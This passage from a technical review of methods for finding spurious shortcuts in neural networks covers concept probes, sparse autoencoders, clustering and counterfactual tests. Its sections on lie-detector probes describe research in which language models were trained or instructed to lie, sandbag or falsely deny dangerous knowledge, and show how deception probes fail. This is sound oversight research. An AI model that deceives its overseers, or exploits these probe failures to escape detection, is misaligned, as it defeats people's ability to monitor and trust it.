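For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a dataset of close-up pictures of skin lesions. They inserted a picture of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma (skin cancer) images and trained a network at each of ten levels. Adding the artifact to the test pictures at the same rate as in training raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% and by 7.0 points for the one trained at 90%, compared with clean pictures, so the networks had learned the shortcut to different degrees. On a fixed set of audit pictures, the share that ICON assigned to the artifact at the output rose with the training rate, from about zero to 43% of the variance explained by the listed features and diagnoses.

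The test for false alarms used the network that had never seen the artifact and nine sets of pictures in which the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the artifact rose to 12% of the total over all listed features and diagnoses, while ICON's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The TCAV scores were high throughout and fluctuated. In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, one version of TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of audit pictures.

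Rane and colleagues assume that the artifact's true importance in the clean network is zero, because the network never trained on it. This could be wrong, since a network can respond to something unfamiliar. But the network was the same in all nine audits, so the rise in the probe's score must have come from the audit data.

The clean network's layers also differed from those of a network trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma pictures. Both networks encoded the artifact in their early layers, but the clean network filtered it out from four layers before the output, while the other kept it up to the output. These shares exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, so the listed features and diagnoses accounted for only a small part of what those layers represented.

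The last two cases are brain-scan models, and nobody knew in advance which shortcuts they used, if any. One predicted binge drinking in middle-aged and older people with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, and the correct answer explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to body mass index, past addiction and the correct answer too, which left open whether the model had found a real sign of drinking in the brain. The researchers then trained a new model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was 53.3%. This supports the view that most of the first model's success depended on sex, although it tests a different model and some signal of drinking may remain.

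The other model predicted age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and left 22% unexplained, with less than 1% for a few other features together. The probe's highest scores after age went to employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure, several of which correlate with age. Rane and colleagues took the five features that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and ran two checks on them:

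- They built test sets in which a feature no longer correlated with age and compared the model's error with that on matched ordinary sets. This was possible for six of the eight features. The error changed by less than 0.07 years in every case, and no change was statistically significant.
- They tested whether the prediction still depended on each feature after accounting for age and the other seven. It did for three: the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use. These were ICON's top three after age. Employment status, sex and income, which only the probe had ranked in its top five, did not pass.

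The probe was partly right, since it also ranked reaction time in its top five. But an auditor who followed its ranking would have started with employment status, which neither check supported (the test set for it could not be built).

ICON's developers acknowledge three limits. It assumes that features are encoded linearly, so it underestimates any that aren't. The unexplained share combines nonlinear encoding with features missing from the list, and ICON can't separate the two. It also can't discover a feature that nobody listed. A fourth limit is that variance favours common features, so a rare shortcut like the hospital's stamp would get a small share even at the output. Rane and colleagues recommend treating ICON's findings as candidates for targeted tests, and the same caution should apply to features that ICON appears to rule out.

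### Truth probes that learned something else

A different problem arises when two labels are identical on every input, as "doctor" and "male" were in the translation example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and shows how it affects probes for truth, which researchers have proposed as lie detectors for language models.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial. The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies is therefore the same whether its label is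 "truth" or "prescribed answer".

The usual score for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards. On the rival conversations, the same probe must satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

so a terrible truth probe is an excellent probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, with rewards until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones. An investigator might conclude that the model had learned to erase or hide the truth. But a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The truth was there, and the first probe had fitted the wrong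 variable.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but Jayabahu could not get any model to lie reliably in that variant.

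Aliasing does not always reverse a probe. Two of the reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes fitted on ally conversations still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The outcome also depends on how the investigator fits the probe. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe refitted to that wording scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe fitted once on a reference wording scored 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, so accuracy on data like the training data could not show which probe tracked the truth.

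Even a perfect truth probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the direction from the better probe, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the tested strengths.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same problem in eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They asked three language models questions under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected one answer in character and one from the ordinary assistant for each question. In total they had 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said.

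On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the standard prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" and from 0.862 to 0.438 for one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest.

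To find out what the probes had learned instead, the researchers wrote test questions in which truth conflicted with one suspected substitute at a time:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express that belief.
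- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]".

The probes did worst on the compliance test. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests, including persona belief, where it scored 0.000. The probes had evidently learned something close to "this answer follows the instructions", which usually coincided with truth in their training data.

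To remedy this, Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer was the disobedient and improbable one. Their new linear probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three conflict tests, which shows that the information was available in the model. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the researchers built the training data to break these correlations. The three tests also don't cover everything. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so it must have been tracking some other, unidentified substitute.

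### When a deception probe meets new data

An auditor rarely knows which substitute a probe has learned and may notice only that it fails on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether such failures come from missing information or a bad choice of direction. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on the two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

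Next they kept only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. New probes trained on each of the other datasets, using only those components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components clearly contained something that separated honest from deceptive answers, but this comparison alone doesn't show that it was deception, because a probe trained on insider-trading examples can learn the quirks of those examples.

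Yoo and Skapars found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they used labels from the new datasets only to choose which components to keep, between 8 and 15 on average, and still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading task and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. On both tasks, the probe did much worse when they kept the same number of components but chose those with the most variance or those the original probe relied on most.

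The method needs labels from the new data, so it gives an upper bound rather than a practical detector. When a language model instead chose 19 components from descriptions of what each seemed to encode, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

Probes trained on one kind of lie can fail badly on another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on cases in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A logistic probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a deeper one, so it ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Probes trained on those cases scored 0.94 and 0.95. However, they read the activations after a follow-up question and may also have learned quirks of the dataset. More complex probes did not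 reliably solve the transfer problem.

The angle between two directions is also a poor predictor of how well probes transfer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously, because the situation gave it a reason. The cosine between the two concept directions was about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, where unrelated directions would give about 0.01. Transfer was better in one direction than the other, which a cosine cannot show because it is symmetric. Probes trained on spontaneous lies identified instructed ones with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 89% on spontaneous ones. When the task was to distinguish fabrication from omission and honesty, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

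Luikham suggests that the way the data were labeled may be part of the reason. In the instructed data, the label came from the instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. A separate language model labeled the spontaneous answers by their content, which removed that cue.

### Why a probe prefers the dominant feature

Probes learn from correlated data by much the same rules as the networks they examine. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work this out for the max-margin solution, which a logistic probe approaches when the penalty on its weights is very small. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along principal component $k$, and $v_k$ is the probe's weight on that component after rescaling it to variance 1, the probe minimises

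$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A component with ten times the variance costs a tenth as much to use. If the background dominates a representation, a probe meant for the bird will therefore tend to use the background wherever the two agree, and fit the exceptions with noise.

Whitening rescales the activations so that all components have equal variance. This removes the preference and requires no labels for the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting probe weights on artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise dimensions. When the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and both features have scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature has an effect of 0.97 on the probe's output by their formula, and the spurious feature has an effect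 of 0.02. These effects do not depend on how large the spurious feature is in the original activations. Holstege and colleagues also report improvements on standard benchmarks.

Whitening can't separate the intended feature from a spurious one that always matches the label. As the match between the spurious feature and the label approaches 100%, the same formula gives both features an effect of about 0.5. Whitening can also inflate small noisy components, and Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances to limit this. An auditor can try a whitened probe alongside an ordinary one with little extra work. If the two disagree on new data, at least one depends on something other than the intended feature.

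Language-model probes for other properties have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for a language learner's proficiency did not generalize to other collections of texts, apparently because they detected the language and topic of the essays.

### Removing a direction does not remove the feature

Research on word vectors gave an early reason not to equate a feature with a single direction. Gonen and Goldberg tested word vectors after a gender direction had been edited out and concluded that the editing only hides the bias. Words that had originally been closer to "he" still clustered together, as did those closer to "she", so "nurse" remained close to "receptionist". A classifier could still recover which of the two a word had been closer to from its edited vector. The bias score had improved because it measured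 only the direction that the editing had removed.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether such scores predict bias in systems built on the vectors. They compared the bias scores of many sets of word vectors with the measured bias of systems that used them to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no reliable correlation across tasks and languages. A score, whether low or high, was therefore not evidence of how fair the finished system was, and an auditor has to measure the system's bias directly.

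Moustafa and colleagues saw a related pattern in deception probes. They repeatedly fitted a linear classifier and projected out the direction it found. On the dataset where probes worked best, the AUROC at the deeper layer was still 0.82 after this, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary probe. They take this to suggest that the signal is partly spread over many directions.

### Sparse autoencoder features

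A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept. If so, a probe built on a few latents might avoid spurious correlations, or at least make them visible.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents outperform ordinary ones, using 113 classification tasks and mainly Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and compared it with five ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on only 14 tasks, and including it among the methods to choose from slightly lowered average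 test accuracy. It also brought no overall gain when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

On eight tasks where the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs, the SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues examined two explanations. The first is that the probes relied on spurious latents. Deleting those latents raised the AUROC on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, but the losses on the new inputs were much larger. The second is that the latents are narrower than their descriptions. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it does not respond to the French phrase. A sensible label therefore does not guarantee that a latent covers the concept.

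Later results are mixed:

- Moustafa and colleagues found SAE features about as good as raw activations for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B, and slightly worse on most datasets.
- *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed how the SAE is trained, which improved its scores on removing spurious correlations and on unfamiliar data. Probes on raw activations still did better on the unfamiliar data.
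- *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports the opposite for images, where SAE features generalised better than the original representations, except in a ResNet.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests why both kinds of probe can fail. A model may pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Two classes that are linearly separable by their features may then not be linearly separable in the activations. The problem appears when familiar features occur in new combinations.

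SAEs helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice a flaw in a dataset. A single SAE latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, and it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. When the researchers checked the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have found the flaw without an SAE, because the ordinary logistic probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

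## Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

Neither a probe nor ICON can find a feature that nobody has thought to label. Other methods try to identify possible shortcuts from the model and the data alone. Each works only if the shortcut has left a particular kind of evidence.

### Early mistakes

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's own mistakes. If a network learns a shortcut first, then early in training it will get most examples right when the shortcut predicts the correct label and most wrong when it doesn't. *Just Train Twice* uses this pattern by stopping a first model early, collecting its errors, and giving those examples more weight in training a second model.

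*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same evidence to build a tree, without anyone having to label the backgrounds. After a first round of training, each example goes to an "easy" branch of its class if the network classified it correctly, and to a "hard" branch if it didn't. The network then learns to predict the branches and can split them again.

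Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the examples is aligned, and that the early model departs from the shortcut's answer in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, equally often for aligned and conflicting examples. In a two-class task, the share of conflicting examples among the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the share is 72%, although conflicting examples make up only 5% of the data. If the early model follows the shortcut less closely, the share falls to 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 11% at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

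The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a patch in a medical dataset. These figures measure the share of each known group that went to the hard branches. Someone inspecting a branch without knowing what to look for would care more about what share of the branch that group makes up.

An auditor also has to collect training errors before the network learns to label every training image correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier eventually did. An auditor who has only the finished model needs held-out data. Another option, which Garg and colleagues mention, is to train two networks on separate halves of the data and collect the confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half.

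LaBonte and Muthukumar call it "tenuous" to assume that networks learn spurious features faster and that these features have simpler representations. Their own XOR network does learn the shortcut first. But when the core feature is easier to learn, most early errors will be on birds that are hard to classify, and mislabelled or blurred pictures cause errors in either case.

### Clusters within a class

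An auditor can also look for hidden groups in the activations. GEORGE, an earlier method that Garg and colleagues describe, estimates subclasses by clustering the representations of a normally trained network.

In the toy model with two features, an encoder that outputs only the background splits the waterbirds into a large cluster for water and a small one for land. An encoder that outputs only the bird puts them all in a single cluster. Clustering within a class therefore distinguishes the shortcut encoder from the core encoder, as long as some pictures are conflicting. It can't distinguish two models that share an encoder and differ only in their readouts.

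Small groups are easy to miss. The standard method, k-means, looks for the split that removes the most variance. If the background is coded as $\pm 1$ and a share $p$ of the class is conflicting, splitting by background removes a variance of $4p(1-p)$. Splitting an unrelated, bell-shaped feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ down the middle removes about $0.64\sigma^2$. The unrelated split therefore removes more variance when $\sigma$ is above about 0.55 with 5% conflicting examples, or above about 0.25 with 1%. A search for two clusters could then miss the backgrounds because of ordinary variation in the birds' poses. Asking for more clusters may recover the small group, but it also produces more groups to inspect.

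Somebody still has to work out what the members of a group have in common. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a model may do badly on a group because of one visual shortcut, several shortcuts, or images that lack evidence for the right answer.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, try to extract the common element automatically. For each class, they take held-out examples that the model rightly assigns to it and examples of other classes that it wrongly assigns to it. They learn a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and project each representation $v$ onto the space that these directions span:

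$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

Training adjusts $A$ so that $s$ stays close to $v$ and the readout assigns both to the same class. If the readout classifies both a gull on water and a sparrow on water as waterbirds, $s$ will ideally capture the water.

A direction can reproduce a model's outputs without isolating the shortcut. In a two-class model whose output depends on a single weighted sum $w \cdot v$, projecting onto $w$ reproduces every output exactly, whatever mixture of bird and background $w$ contains. Zheng and colleagues use the directions they find to retrain the readout and report better robustness on a range of datasets. This is good evidence that the directions are useful for repair, but weaker evidence that they isolate the shortcut. The method also needs a varied held-out set on which the model makes mistakes.

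### Length and direction in sound recordings

In audio, geometry has provided a more specific clue. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed target sounds, such as coughing or a pig, with unrelated backgrounds, such as church bells or a siren, 8 decibels quieter than the targets. The models sorted clips into new classes after seeing only one or five labelled clips of each, a task called few-shot classification. In matched tests, the clips had the same backgrounds as the labelled clips of their class. In shifted tests, classes shared backgrounds, so the background was no longer a reliable guide to the class. With five labelled clips per class, every method in the main comparisons did worse on the shifted tests.

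The researchers then separated each representation $z$ into its length $\lVert z \rVert$ and its direction $z / \lVert z \rVert$, and compared clean clips with mixed ones in a small network, Conv64, trained with fifteen few-shot methods. Adding a background shortened the vectors with every method, from an average of 83.3 to 58.7 with ProtoNet. The direction seemed to change little. The average cosine between a ProtoNet representation and the mean direction of its class's clean clips fell from 0.938 to 0.928, and no method's average fell by more than 0.025. Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that these networks encode the background in the length of the vector and the content in its direction.

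This would explain why methods that compare clips by Euclidean distance are vulnerable, because they treat a shorter vector as a different sound. It also suggests comparing only the angles between vectors as a remedy.

The measurement supports a narrower conclusion, though. A cosine of 0.928 is an angle of about 22 degrees, and two clips each 22 degrees from the class mean can be up to 44 degrees apart. Different backgrounds could therefore push clips in different directions with little effect on the average cosine. The shortcut depends on which background a clip has, but the difference in vector length between clean and mixed clips shows only that a background is present.

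The accuracy results allow a more direct check. If length alone carried the background, a readout that compares angles should lose nothing when the backgrounds shift. The table gives the loss in percentage points, with five labelled clips per class:

| Network | Ordinary linear readout | Angle-based readout |
|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (small) | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| ResNet12 (deeper) | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| CLAP (large, pretrained) | 8.5 | 8.7 |
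| Qwen2-Audio (large, pretrained) | 9.4 | 10.4 |

Ignoring length roughly halved the loss in the small network but didn't help the others. Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that in ResNet12 the background also affects direction. They still favour the explanation by length for the large models, but the results in the table don't support it. The comparison is cleanest for those models because both readouts used the same frozen encoder. Classifying all the new clips together did help, and the best method cut the loss on CLAP to 1.8 points.

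The split between length and direction does reflect the background in one small architecture, but an auditor can't count on finding it in another network. The researchers also knew what the backgrounds were and had clean copies of the clips. Without that knowledge and those copies, an auditor would see only that some vectors are shorter than others. Listening to the clips with the shortest vectors would still be an easy way to look for a possible shortcut.

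### Loops among neurons

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, look at the arrangement of a network's neurons instead of its inputs. They use persistent homology, a technique from topology that records which shapes in a set of points last as one looks at them more and more coarsely:

1. Record every neuron's activation on the same $N$ inputs, which gives one list $a_j$ per neuron.
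2. Define the distance between two neurons as $d(a_i, a_j) = 1 - \rho(a_i, a_j)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of their lists.
3. Connect all neurons closer than a threshold, and raise the threshold gradually.
4. Note the threshold at which each loop of connected neurons appears and the one at which it fills in. The difference is the loop's persistence.

The idea is that a shortcut creates an unusually direct path from input to output. Neurons along that path would become active together, and this pattern would show up as long-lasting loops.

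To test it, they trained ordinary classifiers for ten attributes in CelebA, and other classifiers with a method designed to reduce bias between men and women. For all ten attributes, the five most persistent loops lasted longer on average in the ordinary models. For blond hair, average persistence was 0.138 in the ordinary models and 0.088 in the debiased ones, and worst-group accuracy was 55% and 78% respectively. They also trained networks on pictures with faint added patterns that give networks a shortcut to the class. These networks also differed clearly from those trained on clean pictures, for all six ways of making the patterns.

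This is a notable result for a method that doesn't require naming a suspected shortcut in advance, but the method is hard to apply to a single model. The ordinary classifiers for "oval face" had a worst-group accuracy of only 20%, yet their persistence was 0.077, lower than that of the debiased classifiers for blond hair, so no single threshold could sort these models correctly. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the measure is uncalibrated and doesn't allow direct comparison between different models. The two groups of CelebA models also had different training objectives, which could change the loops for reasons unrelated to gender.

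All these searches needed something to compare the shortcut with. Those based on early errors and clusters used conflicting examples, the audio search used clean clips, and the topological search used models trained to avoid the bias. If every example in the toy model is aligned, searching for clusters, lengths or loops cannot distinguish its two encoders.

A real network that detects water and one that recognises beaks will probably differ in their earlier layers, even if their final representations coincide. A summary of all the neurons might reveal this difference without any examples in which the two cues conflict. But the difference would have to exceed the normal variation between networks, which an auditor can't know without training reference models.

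### Recurring explanations

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it influences the output, often using gradients. A single map is weak evidence of a shortcut, but an odd region that recurs across hundreds of maps is worth investigating. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps of many images and had people inspect the clusters, which exposed classifiers that relied on recurring irrelevant cues.

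*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* builds a statistical test from attribution maps. The method divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution in each image, and takes each region's median rank over the dataset. It then compares the audited model's ranking with those of two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. This can locate cues that people can't see, for instance in brain scans, but someone must first name the attribute.

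*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents an automated concept discovery method that needs no labels for the bias. It decomposes a frozen model's activations into non-negative concept vectors and scores them using gradients on held-out data. Suppressing the vectors it selected substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. This is better evidence than a cluster or a map because the suppression changed the model's behavior. However, the method assumes that one of the vectors represents the spurious feature and little else.

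Maps are similarly limited, because they are most useful when the shortcut occupies a recognisable place, like a tag in a corner. In Nagarajan and colleagues' cats-and-dogs pictures, a faint tint covered the whole image, so no region would have stood out.

### Testing a search with a planted shortcut

To find out whether any of these methods works, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. A planted shortcut provides them, much as the microscope lens did for ICON. A sound test would go as follows:

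1. Choose a cue and insert it into the training examples of one class at several rates, including zero.
2. Train several models at each rate.
3. Measure each model's reliance by adding the cue to test inputs that lack it and counting how many answers switch to that class.
4. Have somebody who doesn't know the cue run the search.
5. Compare the verdicts with the measured reliance. Comparing them with the insertion rate is not enough, because a model may ignore a cue that its training data offered.

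In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods can detect a spurious correlation that nobody has named. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as reliant on a cue if adding it switched more than 85% of the model's answers from other classes to that class, and as normal if none of the cues switched more than 10%.

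Adebayo and colleagues scored attribution maps by visual similarity, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. With the simplest gradient method and tagged hand X-rays, the reliant model's maps scored 0.65 when compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal model's maps scored 0.56, even though that model didn't use the tag. For dog breeds, the normal model scored higher than the reliant one, 0.76 to 0.71. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have had reason to think either model relied on it.

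To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the cue, they also compared the two models' maps on untagged hand X-rays. The similarity was 0.37. They interpret this as a failure to give warning, but by their own definition a high similarity would be the bad sign, and a score this low means that the maps differed. In practice, though, an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a difference on untagged X-rays wouldn't reveal that the cue was a tag.

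Other parts of the experiment support their conclusion more firmly. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers supplied blurred pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes once someone had defined them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. Its scores for the ordinary clinical concepts showed no sign of either.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who knew nothing about possible cues gave the model that relied on a spurious cue a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them warier but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

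*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations and proposed a score for comparing all types of explainers.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) propose a newer method that hides parts of the image. The auditor supplies a list of concepts in words, such as "smiling". For each concept, a vision-language model finds 50 images that show it and locates the patches where it appears. The method then hides those patches and records how much the audited model's output changes.

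For their planted test, they inserted a coloured block, with one colour per class, into 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a classifier at each of the eleven rates. The block was not on the list of concepts. As the classifiers come to rely on it, hiding the real concepts should matter less. Tokas and colleagues correlated the average effect of hiding the listed concepts with the gap in accuracy between clean pictures and pictures with blocks, where a perfect method would score close to 1:

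| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |

This improves on TCAV and works for a cue that nobody listed. But it only signals a possible problem and doesn't identify the cue. The effect of the listed concepts could also fall because a model is badly trained or uses a legitimate feature missing from the list. The fall is visible only in comparison with other models, so an auditor with a single classifier would need a reference model.

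With a long enough list, the method can find possible shortcuts without anyone first suspecting a particular one. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten image-captioning models, using the names of 79 objects. In nine of the models, ties were among the twenty objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words, and in eight, toasters were. In seven, cakes were among the twenty that pushed captions most strongly towards female words.

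The method is likely to miss two kinds of shortcut. The first is anything that cannot be covered up, such as lighting or a general mood, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge. The second is a cue that matters only occasionally, because the method divides each concept's average effect by its standard deviation across images to penalise noisy concepts. Suppose hiding a concept changes the output by 0.5 in one image out of ten and not at all in the rest. The average is 0.05, the standard deviation 0.15 and the score 0.33. A concept with the same average effect and a standard deviation of 0.02 would score 2.5.

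Directly editing images tracks a model's known reliance on a shortcut more closely. *HullProbe* (2026), a test for ship classifiers, planted shortcuts in the colour of the hull and counted how often recolouring it changed a correct answer. Over 35 combinations of shortcut and training method, this rate correlated at −0.97 with worst-group accuracy. In a similar test with cars, the measured reliance was 0.82, 0.30 and 0.05 for strong, medium and weak shortcuts. Both tests measured shortcuts that the researchers had already named. *HullProbe* also warns that success with planted cues doesn't make the measure a ground truth for natural pictures, where cues are messier.

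### What an empty search is worth

The best recent results for a search that doesn't specify the shortcut in advance come from work on audio. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The search detected all four and described three clearly, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut.

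Finding all four shortcuts is encouraging, but a method that misses half of all shortcuts would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. A search that finds nothing in a new model is therefore evidence against a shortcut only if the same method has found planted shortcuts of similar kind and strength in similar models.

The contents of the audit data also matter. If a cue appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of not containing it, and images with the cue but a conflicting label will be rarer still. Tests with planted cues may also overstate how well a method works, because they often involve one cue at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explicitly makes this simplification but notes that several cues can be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that a stronger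 shortcut can hide a weaker one from their method, so it is worth searching again after repairing any shortcut the first search found.

A search that does produce a suspect hasn't yet convicted it. The cluster may come from a background that the readout ignores, and the map may highlight a tag that has no effect on the answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore screens its suspects. For a cue associated with the label $y_k$, it takes the examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks how often the model predicts $y_k$ anyway:

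$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \neq y_k)$$

A cue remains suspect if the model wrongly predicts the associated class significantly more often when the cue is present than when it is absent. For example, a bird classifier might call landbirds "waterbirds" more often when they appear against water. If the data contain no landbirds against water, the auditor can't measure that error rate or use it to rule out the cue.

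Even a large difference in natural photographs could have another cause, since landbirds near water may belong to different species from those in a forest. For this reason, *UNMASK* then tests the surviving cues with counterfactual texts.

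## Changing one feature of the input

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in one chosen feature and in nothing else that matters to the task, such as images of the same gull against the ocean and against a forest. If the classifier's prediction changes, the bird did not cause the change. Testing such pairs avoids both of the problems that let two decision rules share one geometry, because it supplies conflicting examples that the audit data may lack and runs each image through the whole model, including the readout.

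### The procedure

1. Name the suspected feature and write down which answer it should favour. For the bird classifier, water should favour "waterbird".
2. Take a sample of inputs and make a second version of each with the feature changed. Include changes in both directions, from water to land and from land to water.
3. Ask people who can't see the model's answers to label both versions, and drop any pair in which the correct answer has changed.
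4. Make a third version with a control edit, which alters about as much of the input but leaves both the core feature and the suspected feature alone. For a gull over the ocean, paste the gull onto a different picture of the ocean.
5. Run the model on all three versions. Record its answers and the probability it gives to the answer that the suspected feature favours.

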